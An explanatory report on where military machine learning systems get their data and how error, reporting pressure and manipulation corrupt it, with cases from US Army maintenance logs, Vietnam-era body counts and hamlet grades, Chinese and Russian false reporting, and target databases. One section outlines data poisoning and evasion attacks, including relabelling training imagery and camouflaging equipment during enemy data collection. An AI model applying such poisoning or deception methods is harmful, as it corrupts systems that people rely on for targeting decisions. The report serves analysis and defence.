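# Data sources and corruption risks in military machine learning systems

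## What data do military machine learning systems use?

In machine learning, a computer works out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces use it to forecast when an engine part will fail (predictive maintenance), to pick out vehicles and people in pictures (target recognition), to warn of incoming drones and missiles, and to sort information for commanders (decision support). The Maven Smart System, prominent US military software made by Palantir, combines many data feeds for intelligence and targeting. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reports that US commanders in the war against Iran used Maven to get information in minutes that once took hours or days.

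Military machine learning systems use two broad kinds of data. Human-reported data, such as a mechanic's log or a patrol's account of an ambush, depend on what a person chose or was ordered to record. Sensor data come from instruments that measure light, heat, radio waves or sound. Many inputs are mixed sources, which combine the two. The most common are photographs that people have labeled, for example with the word "tank", and most target recognition depends on them.

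### How a model learns from examples

Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, gives the example of an air-defence rule that treats any object approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. If a programmer writes that rule, an officer can read it and object that airliners also fly that fast. A machine learning model may learn much the same rule without anyone writing it, if enough of the examples that people labelled "incoming threat" were fast and approaching. Its users may then not know that the model makes this assumption.

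In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022) explains the usual method, supervised learning, to fellow military officers. Each training example consists of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, the answer someone has attached to it. The model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that takes in the photograph and returns a score for each possible label. If it gives "tank" a score of 0.3 and the label is "tank", the training program shifts the numbers slightly to raise that score, then goes on to the next example. Training looks for the settings that minimize the average of L(f(x), y), where x is the photograph, f(x) the model's answer, y the label, and L a penalty for the difference between the answer and the label.

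That formula does not include the real vehicle, so if somebody has labelled a lorry "tank", training pushes the model towards calling such lorries tanks, and the measured error goes down. Whitty also describes unsupervised learning, in which the program sorts unlabelled data into groups of similar items. An analyst still has to work out what each group contains.

Machine learning systems need many examples because a computer starts with none of the background knowledge that a person brings to a picture. Samuel Bendett, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, says in The Star's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) that a machine must be trained even in what is or isn't a road or an ambush. Allen (2017) reports that people individually labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that gave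 the Maven Smart System its name. The team wanted a million images within weeks, to cover different altitudes, viewing angles, resolutions and densities of objects. Later efforts are larger. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that it has 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield. The NGA, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, mentions plans in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* for a labelling effort worth more than $700 million.

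Developers test a finished model on examples that they kept out of training. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes a test set that shows a given Russian tank in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. These variations make the test demanding for the model, but it is less effective at revealing labelling errors. People label the test pictures as well, often under the same guidelines, and a mistake repeated in both sets will not lower the score.

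### Where data enter a system

Training data, the examples just described, shape a model before anyone uses it. Live input is what the finished model receives in use, such as video from a drone. Many systems also use a reference database, whose records they treat as fact. A vision model may find a walled compound with vehicles in the yard, but the system usually needs a record that somebody made earlier, perhaps years earlier, to identify the compound as a barracks or a clinic. Kahn and colleagues describe Israel's Lavender system as searching large databases of suspected combatants. Its results can be no better than people's reasons for entering those names.

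How far a fault spreads depends on where it enters the system. A smudged lens spoils the system's judgements on one flight. A fault in the training data affects every copy of the model, and a false record in a reference database distorts the results of every query that uses it until someone corrects it.

Data also pass from one system to another and from operations into training. Griselda, a Ukrainian text-analysis program that CSIS describes, extracts places and equipment from soldiers' chat messages and intercepted Russian calls, then sends the results to Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map. One soldier's message can therefore become a mark on the map that other units may treat as fact. Mission footage is also used to train later models. For this reason, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies, advises organisations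 to protect new data and user feedback as strictly as the original training data.

### The main inputs

The table sets out the inputs that matter most, roughly in order from human report to instrument.

| Input | Who or what originates it | Human steps on the way | Typical military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and readiness records | Mechanics, crews and unit staff; some engines also log their own readings | Someone notices a fault, picks a code and writes a note; a superior signs off the unit's rating | Predictive maintenance |
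| Patrol and incident reports | Soldiers, and civilians with reporting apps | A witness decides what counts as an incident and estimates place, time and numbers; staff summarise | Attack warning, decision support |
| Informants' reports | People with access to places or groups that an army cannot watch itself | The informant chooses what to tell; a handler questions, translates, writes up and grades it | Decision support, new target records |
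| Target records | Intelligence analysts, who draw on the other inputs | An analyst decides what a site or person is; others review the entry and should keep it current | Decision support: matching a detection to a known target |
| Open-source text | Journalists, officials, social media users | The writer selects; collectors choose which channels to search and what to believe | Attack warning, locating equipment |
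| Intercepted communications | A receiver records the signal; the speakers supply the content | Linguists or software transcribe and translate; analysts interpret slang and code words | Attack warning, decision support |
| Optical and infrared imagery | Cameras on satellites, aircraft, drones and masts | Operators aim the camera; annotators label objects; analysts interpret | Target recognition |
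| Radar | An antenna that sends out radio waves and measures the echoes | Operators choose area and mode; specialists label images that look little like photographs | Attack warning, target recognition at night and through cloud |
| Acoustic data | Microphones | Engineers choose the sites; people label recordings by what made the sound | Warning of drones and missiles |
| Position broadcasts | Transponders on ships and aircraft that transmit identity and location | Crews type in some details, such as a ship's destination, and can switch the device off | Decision support: following traffic, flagging odd routes |

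Few of these inputs were created for machine learning. US officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *AI's Data Hunger Will Drive Intelligence Collection* said that the Pentagon's huge archives, from drone video to maintenance records, were so disorganized that a learning algorithm could not use them without an expensive clean-up. Units had gathered the material for immediate operations, and nobody had planned for people or computers to use it later.

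Instruments produce incomplete or inexact data even when they work perfectly. A satellite position is never exact, and an infrared camera, as Just Security notes, records no colour. Better infrared footage will therefore not help identify an ambulance that is recognisable only by its colour.

Software now does much of the work on text data that clerks and linguists once did. Griselda's founder told CSIS that it cuts the human labour of processing messages and intercepts by about 99 percent. This is the maker's own estimate, and it doesn't cover accuracy. The software saves labour on transcribing and sorting, but what a frightened or boastful soldier says on a recording is as unreliable as before. Software can also give inconsistent results. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a mission report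 well but gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day.

### From camera to training example

People make decisions in turning drone video into labelled training examples, even though the video looks like pure sensor data. Ukraine's unusually detailed description of its own process makes it possible to follow a video from the camera to a labelled example and identify where those decisions occur.

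1. A commander chooses where the drone flies, and the crew chooses where to point it. The footage will show mostly places where somebody expected to find the enemy.
2. The crew uploads the video. Under a bonus scheme that The Washington Times (2025) describes, units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for new equipment. A ministry team with AI tools reviews each hit before it awards the points. Crews thus have a good reason to upload a successful strike, and less of one to upload a miss.
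3. Operators watch the stream and log what they notice: a tank's position, a destroyed vehicle, an artillery strike. Several can log events on the same stream together. Software moves busy scenes up the queue and quiet fields down it, CSIS reports, so human attention is uneven from the start.
4. Someone selects material for the training collection. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that it adds data of practical value in combat, and deciding what has such value is a judgement.
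5. A team writes the labelling rules. These settle which categories exist and what annotators must note about resolution, season and so on. Such rules change along the way: The Intercept (2019) found that engineers on Project Maven were still improving theirs in the first month of labelling.
6. An annotator marks an object in the frame and picks a category for it. In Ukraine volunteers do much of this work, to government standards, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). For Maven, Google passed some of it to crowd workers who did not know that the client was the military. Annotators make mistakes, and on a blurred frame two careful people may disagree.
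7. A developer decides what the weapon is to destroy and then picks thousands or tens of thousands of matching images, as UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* recounts from a New York Times report. The developer must also decide how many false alarms and missed targets are acceptable.

Human and sensor data are better understood as two ends of a scale than as separate categories. Readings from a temperature probe in an engine are near the sensor end, and an informant's story is near the human end. A labelled camera frame falls somewhere between, because the camera supplies the pixels and people supply nearly everything that gives them meaning. So does an intercepted call, in which a machine accurately records whatever a person chose to say.

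Ukraine's ePPO app combines features of sensor data and human reports. About 200,000 active users report what is flying overhead by selecting drone, missile, aircraft or helicopter and pressing a red button. CSIS reports that the data reach the air defence map within two to seven seconds and that software uses them to estimate a trajectory. On the map, the reports work like readings from a sensor network, but each is one person's opinion of a noise or a shape in the sky.

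### Error, reporting pressure and manipulation

In this report, corruption means any gap between the data and the truth, whatever its cause. Three causes are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies.

Error is corruption that nobody intends or gains from. For example, a clerk swaps two digits in a grid reference, and the map shows a depot four kilometres from its true position. Reporting pressure means incentives or fear that lead people to record what others expect of them. A lieutenant might list a broken-down vehicle as ready because the colonel has promised the general a full company. Manipulation is deliberate corruption by an adversary or an insider. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks, which then appear in drone footage as if they were real.

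The cause of errors matters because some causes produce random error and others produce bias, a distinction NSA takes from statistics. Random error distorts single readings but evens out on average, while bias distorts them all in the same direction. If swapped digits scatter the reported positions of a depot across the map, the true position may still emerge from enough reports. But when lieutenants under pressure all round upwards, a thousand reports give a figure just as wrong as ten would, and it looks much more reliable. Honest mistakes can also cause bias. NSA mentions a feed whose units change from miles to kilometres without the model's training data reflecting the change, which makes every distance wrong by the same factor. More data may therefore not help even when nobody has deliberately distorted it.

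### When accurate data mislead

A model can also fail when all its training data is accurate. Distribution shift, which the NSA also calls data drift, is a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. For example, in 2022 the team behind Ukraine's Avengers platform collected and labelled footage from fixed cameras along main roads and trained models to recognise Russian equipment driving past. Then the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine and the columns stopped coming. CSIS reports that the models lost much of their use, although the footage was still accurate and the labels were presumably as good as before. The team switched to drone video, which had different angles, resolutions and object sizes.

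Smaller changes have the same effect. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense that pictures from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may be unsuitable for training a low-flying attack drone, and that even the type of camera matters. Developers often train separate models for separate sectors of the front. Models need fresh data to handle such changes, and collecting it takes time. When a new kind of drone appears, the makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of listening stations, need about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain their software. Fighting also hampers data collection, so gaps in the training data are hard to avoid. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform as well in the field as in tests.

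NSA's rule of thumb is that a slow decline suggests drift and a sudden drop suggests tampering. The rule works less well on a battlefield than on an office network, because a retreat or a new type of drone can change the input abruptly without any tampering, and a patient adversary can tamper slowly.

### Poisoning a model and deceiving it

An adversary can attack a model before or after it has learned, as Whitty explains. Data poisoning is manipulation of the training data, or of documents that a model consults, to change how the model behaves. Someone who broke into the Avengers collection and relabelled one type of launcher as a lorry would poison every model later trained on it. An adversary can also deceive a finished model by giving it misleading live input, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Researchers have done this to road-sign readers by putting a few stickers on a stop sign,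 though a human driver would ignore the stickers. According to the OECD's summary, a 2025 taxonomy by the US standards agency NIST also divides attacks by stage and calls the deception of a finished model "evasion".

To poison a model, an attacker has to get something into the training data, either by breaking in or by planting material where the developers will collect it, such as the open channels where Ukrainian volunteers search for pictures of Russian vehicles. The effect may last as long as the model is in service. To deceive a model, an attacker only has to put something in front of the sensor, but the trick has to work each time, and a second sensor or an alert operator may expose it.

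Some methods belong to both. Whitty suggests that an army could camouflage its equipment consistently while an enemy gathers training data, then make it look different in battle. The enemy's pictures would all be genuine and correctly labeled, so checking the files for tampering would find nothing, but the model would still have learned the wrong features.

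## How do incentives distort what soldiers and commanders report?

People often record false information without meaning to deceive anyone. A mechanic who types a made-up number into a maintenance log usually just wants to close the screen and get back to the vehicle. Armies hope to train predictive maintenance models on these logs, so the made-up numbers could end up in the training data.

In *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola et al., 2026), six captains at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center measured the problem in their own service. They examined 4,097 records of the Caterpillar D7 bulldozer, containing 196,516 observations, and judged more than 82 percent of the observations useless. About 62 percent of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies in their records, such as an odometer reading lower than the one before it.

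The article does not define "useless", and the 62 percent is a share of vehicles, not readings. A record holds about 48 observations on average, and one impossible value may be enough to mark the vehicle as anomalous. But a check for impossible values misses every false reading that looks plausible. The figures also don't show what caused the anomalies. An odometer may seem to run backwards because a mechanic guessed, a clerk dropped a digit or the workshop fitted a new meter.

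Labour records give a better idea of the cause. Army rules require maintenance staff to enter their hours in GCSS-Army, the service's logistics software. Commanders use the hours to calculate a utilization rate, roughly the share of working time that goes into maintenance. The standard is 50 percent for soldiers and 85 percent for civilians, and superiors assess commanders on the rate every quarter. Callahan and colleagues found that in a typical month, over half of the entries were 0.1 or 0.2 hours (six or twelve minutes).

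Some jobs do take six minutes, but most entries were under an hour even for tasks that should take several, according to the Army's technical manuals. A skilled mechanic may beat the manual's time, but probably not by that much. The captains conclude from this pattern that soldiers probably enter arbitrary values to satisfy a daily requirement. They do not report timing any jobs or asking mechanics what they did.

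Their explanation rests on three incentives. The first is the benefit to the person reporting, which is close to nothing because mechanics seldom use the hours they enter and GCSS-Army has no built-in way to display them. The second is the effort accuracy takes. A mechanic has to track time while working, then type it into a blank field that isn't linked to the manual's expected time, often while other jobs wait. The third is pressure from above. Many units stress high utilization, and some push for 100 percent whatever the workload, so a low figure can seem riskier than a false one. An order to report every day then produces more entries but gives nobody a reason to make them accurate.

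### How a correct total hides false entries

Suppose a workshop does ten jobs in a week and each takes two hours. The mechanics log eight of them as 0.1 hours. On Friday somebody notices that the total is far too low, so the mechanics log the last two as 9.6 hours each. The total (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 9.6 = 20 hours) and the average of two hours per job are then correct, but every entry is wrong. Callahan and colleagues describe the same effect in the Army's summaries, where a few very large entries balance the many that are close to zero.

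A commander who only wants the total may never notice, but a model trained on the individual entries can learn the wrong job length. The result depends partly on how training penalizes errors. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best single guess is the middle value, so the model predicts six minutes for a two-hour job. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best single guess is the average, which happens to be the correct two hours.

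False time entries can hide how long different kinds of repair take. Suppose mechanics complete five one-hour brake repairs and five three-hour gearbox repairs, but log 0.1 hours for each of the first eight jobs and assign the rest of the 20 hours to the last two, on Friday. The total is correct, but the log no longer shows that gearbox repairs take longer. A model could easily learn instead that Friday's jobs take all day. Testing it on other entries from the same log would not expose the fault, because a model that always predicts 0.1 hours would exactly match eight entries out of ten.

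Developers can try to clean the data first, usually by keeping only entries that pass a check, but Callahan and colleagues report that too many Army records fail. They think the remaining records may be enough for a one-off analysis but not for prediction across the whole service. A filter that removes all six-minute entries also removes records of genuine six-minute jobs, and it still lets through an invented "2.0".

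### Body counts in Vietnam

Reports on whether a commander is winning affect careers, while a bulldozer's odometer reading seldom does. The American war in Vietnam left unusually full records of how career incentives affected such reports.

*Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military has measured its progress, describes its 1966 strategy of killing enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them. The point at which losses overtook recruitment was called the "crossover point". Units therefore reported how many enemies they had killed, and this body count was the main measure of progress until 1968. Headquarters wanted to see the crossover point approach, and some units inflated their counts to please it. Others could not confirm how many they had killed. Units also disagreed about whom to count, and some included dead civilians.

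Many of the generals who received these reports distrusted them. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a 60-question survey to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. According to Jones (2026), 64 percent replied, anonymously, and 61 percent of those called the body counts "often inflated". One wrote that the false reporting was "a blot on the honor of the Army". These men had little to gain from discrediting figures that had passed through their own headquarters. But the survey collected opinions after American troops had left, and generals with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

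The totals may have been much more accurate than the individual reports. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American estimates were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, based on what is now known about North Vietnamese casualties. More of the counted dead came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious, than from the small infantry patrols that had the most opportunity to exaggerate. Inflated reports may also have offset deaths that no American was there to count.

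This estimate is compatible with the generals' answers for the same reason that the workshop's total was right. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total even though the individual entries are wrong. A strategy of attrition relied on the total, but a machine learning model would use the entries, for instance to find which tactics or units got the best results, and it would favour the units that exaggerated most. Where units had counted dead civilians as enemies, it would also treat killing civilians as success.

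### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In January 1967 the US mission in South Vietnam began a second, more ambitious measurement, the Hamlet Evaluation System. Each month, American advisers in each district graded every hamlet's military, political and economic condition, from A for the most secure to E. Mushen and Schroden put the number of hamlets at 11,000 to 13,000. Computers in Saigon compiled the grades.

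The Army soon hired a contractor to find out whether the advisers' grades could be trusted. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) surveyed 40 district advisers, while Vietnamese students questioned villagers and hamlet chiefs. The researchers had no independent record to check the grades against, so they measured agreement between observers. In 28 districts they compared the adviser's average grade with their own analysts' judgement. The two agreed in 20 districts, and the adviser's grade was higher in seven (25 percent) and lower in one (4 percent).

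Pool and colleagues concluded that the advisers were not inflating their grades, although such a lopsided gap looks like inflation. Grades did not climb steadily over an adviser's tour. Only one of the 40 advisers said he considered how his superior would receive the grades. Two reported pressure from the South Vietnamese district chief, but it failed in both cases. Officers may be reluctant to admit to padding in a study commissioned by the Army, and the researchers allowed that some deterioration might be going unreported.

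Their data suggest another explanation, that the advisers did not know enough. Of the 16 advisers with language training, one graded too high, compared with six of the 12 without it. None of the nine districts with a civilian adviser had grades that were too high, compared with seven of the 19 without one. None of the ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets graded too high, but three of the five with 80 or more did. The samples are small, but an overworked officer who cannot talk to the villagers is likely to miss bad news more often than good, so honest ignorance can produce the same upward bias as fear of a superior. The two causes need different remedies, since an interpreter helps with ignorance but not with fear.

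The grades may also have been fairly honest because few people cared about them. Only four of the 18 provincial headquarters in the sample definitely emphasized the report. Pool and colleagues wanted commanders to take it more seriously but warned that subordinates might interpret this as a call to show progress. They saw a particular danger in how superiors judged advisers. Provincial officials had no common standard for judging them and knew little about what happened in the districts, so they could easily start judging advisers by whether hamlet grades rose or fell.

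### Answers that moved bombs

From 1969, a mainframe computer worked out the grade, which the adviser had previously chosen. It used the answers that advisers and their staff gave to 169 monthly and quarterly questions. The economists Dell and Querubin, who recovered the old computer tapes, describe this revised system in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017).

It did so with Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The program began by treating the five grades as equally likely. For each possible answer it held a table of how probable that answer would be in an A hamlet, a B hamlet and so on. It multiplied these probabilities together across the answers, scaled the results so that they added up to 1, and calculated

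score = 5 × P(A) + 4 × P(B) + 3 × P(C) + 2 × P(D) + 1 × P(E),

which it rounded to the nearest whole number. The program did this separately for 19 groups of questions and then combined the rounded scores by fixed rules.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much one answer can matter. Suppose the question is whether guerrillas entered the hamlet at night, and the chance of a "no" is 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.8 in a B, 0.6 in a C, 0.4 in a D and 0.2 in an E. A "no" gives a score of 3.6, which rounds to 4, a B, while a "yes" gives 2.1, which rounds to 2, a D. Real groups contained more questions, so each answer had less effect.

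The program's output depended entirely on human judgement. It used probabilities that officers supplied in a survey rather than learning them from examples, so it was not machine learning. The officers' estimates varied so widely that the designers discarded the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Dell and Querubin note that the probabilities were kept secret from people in the field. Advisers could not calculate which answers would raise a hamlet from C to B, though they could guess that reporting a quiet month would look better than reporting an attack. David Donovan, a veteran who watched the collection, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers left the job to subordinates or hurried through it, and that they improved their answers over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was widespread, because scores tended to fall during the period they studied. The falling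 scores are evidence that advisers did not report steady improvement everywhere, but reports could still have been inflated if conditions worsened faster than the scores fell.

Military planners used the grades when they chose where to bomb. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it, which were alike in most other ways. Scoring just below the threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes in the next quarter by 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28 percent. The strikes made those hamlets less secure, which lowered their next grade and made more strikes likely. A wrongly pessimistic answer could therefore help bring about the insecurity it described, and checking it later against new data would have seemed to confirm it.

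### Fear of bad news in China's military

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that China's purges have made honest reporting dangerous and that this will harm the country's military AI. In Vietnam, by contrast, nobody faced prison for grading a hamlet honestly.

Chinese official sources document part of this. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's most senior generals. That left two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces: Xi Jinping and a career discipline inspector. At the end of 2025 the commission had issued disciplinary rules warning against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim searched the military's official newspaper, the People's Liberation Army Daily, for a Chinese term meaning data fabrication and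 found it six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

The rules show that China's leaders believe units fake their readiness, but not how common this is. The newspaper may mention fabrication more often because of a campaign against it.

Lim infers that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will tell the leadership what it wants to hear. Lim also expects software that helps commanders decide to take in these readiness, supply and personnel reports and repeat their falsehoods in a form that looks precise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* similarly argues that planning tools trained on censored intelligence lead China to overrate its chances in a war over Taiwan. Neither work identifies a Chinese system that gave a wrong answer because of a false report. Secrecy might explain the lack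 of examples, but developers might also rely on simulations or discard reports they do not believe.

A purge could make reports more honest or less. An officer may fear reporting that a unit is unready, but may also fear being caught with invented figures, particularly under the new rules. Which fear is stronger depends on what superiors actually punish, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

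Chinese officers certainly know that bad data spoil a model. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read about 370 articles on military theory that the same newspaper published in 2023. They discuss bias in training data, unlabelled and incomplete data, and enemy deception. Lim counted some 340 articles since 2018 that link AI to the quality or management of data, including one that warns that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. But among roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, Lim's keyword searches found none that connects the purges with the data military AI would use. Lim acknowledges that editors may be unable to print such a thing, but that would also prevent officers from working out a remedy in the military's main newspaper.

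### "Beautiful reports" in Russia and elsewhere

False reporting in Russia's army is better documented, because outsiders can check its claims against what happened on the ground. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's top general claims over 500 km² seized in Ukraine in January* reports that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, claimed Russia had seized more than 500 square kilometres in January 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group that maps the front, counted 265. 112.ua reports that the General Staff claimed to have seized over 300 settlements in 2025, while the institute counted 252.

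Briefings to Russia's leaders are more telling evidence than public claims, which may be propaganda that nobody in Moscow believes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) describes briefings to Vladimir Putin that December in which Gerasimov exaggerated even more than the defence minister had a day earlier, as if the two were competing. A purported Defence Ministry map that leaked in 2026 marked several towns as captured that Russian troops had never taken, according to Euromaidan Press. The institute thinks such reports probably lead the Kremlin to make increasingly unrealistic demands. Those demands would give commanders more reason to lie.

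Russian bloggers who support the war call distorted reports "beautiful reports" and complain that they get people killed. *Putin's Phantom Victories*, a Russian opposition commentary on Khodorkovsky's blog, describes one way this can happen. Troops speak of capturing a village "on credit" when a commander reports it taken and plans to take it later. Higher headquarters may then order the next attack from a line that its troops do not hold.

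The practice extends beyond Russia and dictatorships. According to Euromaidan Press, Bogdan Krotevych of Ukraine's Azov brigade said that Ukrainian brigade commanders lie because those who tell the truth risk an investigation or a transfer. War on the Rocks' *Self-Deception and the ‘Conspiracy of Optimism’* describes a milder version among US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, where senior leaders' cheerful public statements influenced what subordinates reported, whether or not the leaders intended it.

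As with China, the link between false reports and faulty AI is an inference. The Russian cases concern maps and briefings, and no published case traces one of them to a model's output. But false reports could easily cause errors if software uses the official map as a reference database. A program that plans supply routes would then send lorries to a village captured only "on credit", just as it would to one that Russian forces actually hold.

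### Can sensors bypass the reporting chain?

A leader who distrusts subordinates might hope to do without their reports. Lim agrees that this is partly possible, since inflated readiness reports have little effect on systems for targeting, computer vision or undersea tracking, which learn mostly from sensor data.

Instruments help when they directly measure what is being judged and the people being judged cannot interfere. A bulldozer that transmitted its own odometer reading would eliminate guesses and typing mistakes, but it would not record how long a mechanic worked on it or whether the repair was any good. Callahan and colleagues observe that the Army still relies heavily on manual entry even as sensors take over more of the data collection. A camera in an unready unit might count the tanks, but it could not establish whether the crews know how to fight in them, which is the sort of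 information readiness reports are meant to cover.

The people being judged also often film the evidence themselves. Khodorkovsky's blog mentions a Russian soldiers' word, *flagvtyk*, for photographing a squad with a flag in a ruined village as proof of its capture. A Ukrainian military spokesman told RBC-Ukraine that Russian units film some of these scenes far from the front and send them to headquarters as evidence. Sometimes, the spokesman said, a small group slips behind Ukrainian lines, films itself raising a flag and claims to have taken the place. The spokesman represents the other side in the war, and also thought the videos were meant mainly for foreign researchers.

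Since June 2026, Russian sources have also posted flag-raising videos altered with AI, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*. The institute attributes the videos to particular units rather than to a central policy. It suggests that some units may want to convince their superiors that they have met the Kremlin's deadlines, though they may equally be addressing the public.

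If even some of these videos were meant for headquarters, units have faked footage to meet a demand for visual proof. In that case, the pressures that distort written reports can also distort video from a unit's own camera. Selective reporting is less drastic than fabrication but has a similar effect, as when Ukrainian drone crews choose which strikes to upload for points.

Soldiers and commanders find it harder to manipulate data from sensors that somebody else controls, such as satellites. But this data only helps if leaders want accurate information. Russia has its own reconnaissance satellites and drones, and there was ample evidence that its forces had not taken the town of Kupiansk in November 2025, but Putin and senior commanders claimed that they had. Automation can bypass the reporting chain for physical facts that an independent instrument can record. It helps much less with training,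 morale and the quality of work, which decision-support tools also need data on.

### Changing the incentives

In 1968, Pool and colleagues proposed remedies that would suit a modern database. Superiors should judge advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress, and let them raise or lower a grade without justifying it. An adviser who had merely changed his mind about a hamlet should mark the new grade with an asterisk, so that analysts would not mistake it for a change in the hamlet. Without this simple form of provenance, a model trained on the grades would learn that hamlets suddenly improve or decline whenever a new adviser arrives.

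Callahan and colleagues describe a working example, the Aviation Maintenance Analytics Platform (AMAP), which tracks the training of the Army's aircraft mechanics. Units previously kept these records on paper, updated them at most once a week, and copied the same details onto multiple forms. They sometimes spent a week on an audit to fill gaps in the records. Commanders could not see which skills their mechanics lacked.

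AMAP changed each of the three incentives. Mechanics now see their own progress and get reminders of deadlines, so the record is of some use to the person who makes it. They log a task where and when they do it, and the software fills in known details and flags impossible entries, so accurate records take less effort. The platform also meets an existing reporting requirement, so nobody does the paperwork twice, and supervisors get live summaries without compiling spreadsheets.

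It is unclear how well this worked. Callahan and colleagues call the resulting data clean and reliable, and they report that units across Army aviation have adopted the platform, which is still experimental. Adoption suggests that people prefer the platform to paper, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a convenient system also makes it easier to tick a box for training that never took place. The article gives no error rates from before or after the change and no comparison with units that kept their paper binders.

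The article does describe a model that predicts how capable a mechanic is, using data AMAP has collected since 2023. Among the strongest predictors were days in service, the variety of faults a mechanic had worked on, and average man-hours. The article does not explain how the team measured capability. If the measure was a supervisor's evaluation, the model shows that evaluations are predictable, which they could be even if supervisors were too generous. The man-hours are also doubtful, because the article found labour hours in GCSS-Army very unreliable. If AMAP takes its man-hours from that system, its data include the six-minute jobs.

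Inspectors could test the logs directly without much difficulty by watching a random sample of tasks, in units with and without AMAP, and comparing what they saw with what the mechanics logged. The results should go to the data team and not to the mechanics' commanders, because otherwise mechanics would try to look good on the inspection too. AMAP's live summaries, which let commanders spot gaps in training, carry the same risk because every mechanic knows the commander is looking at them.

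## What goes wrong in intelligence reports and target databases?

Intelligence records are harder to check than maintenance logs, which an inspector can verify by watching the mechanic at work. Most intelligence records describe people and buildings in places that an army cannot enter, so mistakes can last for years, and some are discovered only after a missile has hit the wrong building.

### From an account to a record

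An informant might tell a handler, the officer who meets and questions informants, that a cousin saw men carrying crates into a walled house last spring. The handler translates the story, writes it up and grades it. NATO armies use a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. A new informant with an unconfirmed story gets F6, because nobody can yet judge the source or the story. An analyst reads the write-up alongside other reports and concludes that the house is probably an arms store. The entry in the target database may then contain only coordinates, a name and the category "arms store", without the grade or the analyst's "probably".

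An image becomes a database entry in fewer steps. An analyst studies a satellite picture of a walled compound near a harbour, sees guard posts and rows of vehicles, and decides it is a naval base. Only that judgement goes into the database. A former senior defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, under layers of oversight. After that, the entry might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike.

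Analysts' uncertainty tends to get lost first. If they are 70 percent sure of each of ten entries, about three of the ten will be wrong. But if the database records only a building's function and not how sure the analysts were, all ten will look as certain as the entry for the enemy's defence ministry.

Dates can also be missing or misleading. Some databases show when someone last edited a record, so a clerk who corrects the spelling of a street name can make ten-year-old information look new. If a record doesn't list its source, nobody will know to withdraw it if the informant behind it later turns out to have lied.

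The entry then passes to people further removed from its original sources. According to Defense One (2026), US planners convert the target database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write the orders that send units to attack. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that the software resembles "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots that each give a location's coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. Commanders can take in hundreds of dots at a glance, but unless the designers make the age of the information visible, a dot based on last week's picture looks the same as one based on a picture from ten years ago.

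### Paid, vengeful and invented reports

Informants have their own reasons for talking, including money. After the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the United States offered large bounties for suspected members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Mark and Joshua Denbeaux, lawyers who represented prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, estimated from government files in 2006 that Pakistan or Afghanistan's Northern Alliance had captured 86 percent of the prisoners held there. The estimate means that most of the prisoners came from captors who could expect a reward, but it doesn't show how many were innocent.

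Other informants want revenge. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas collects cases from many wars in which people denounced neighbours over private quarrels. Such reports are hard to catch because the accuser knows the victim well enough to give a correct name, address and daily routine, and only the accusation is false. If an army enters these names in a database of suspected fighters and trains a model on it to find more, the model will partly learn the traits of people who have personal enemies.

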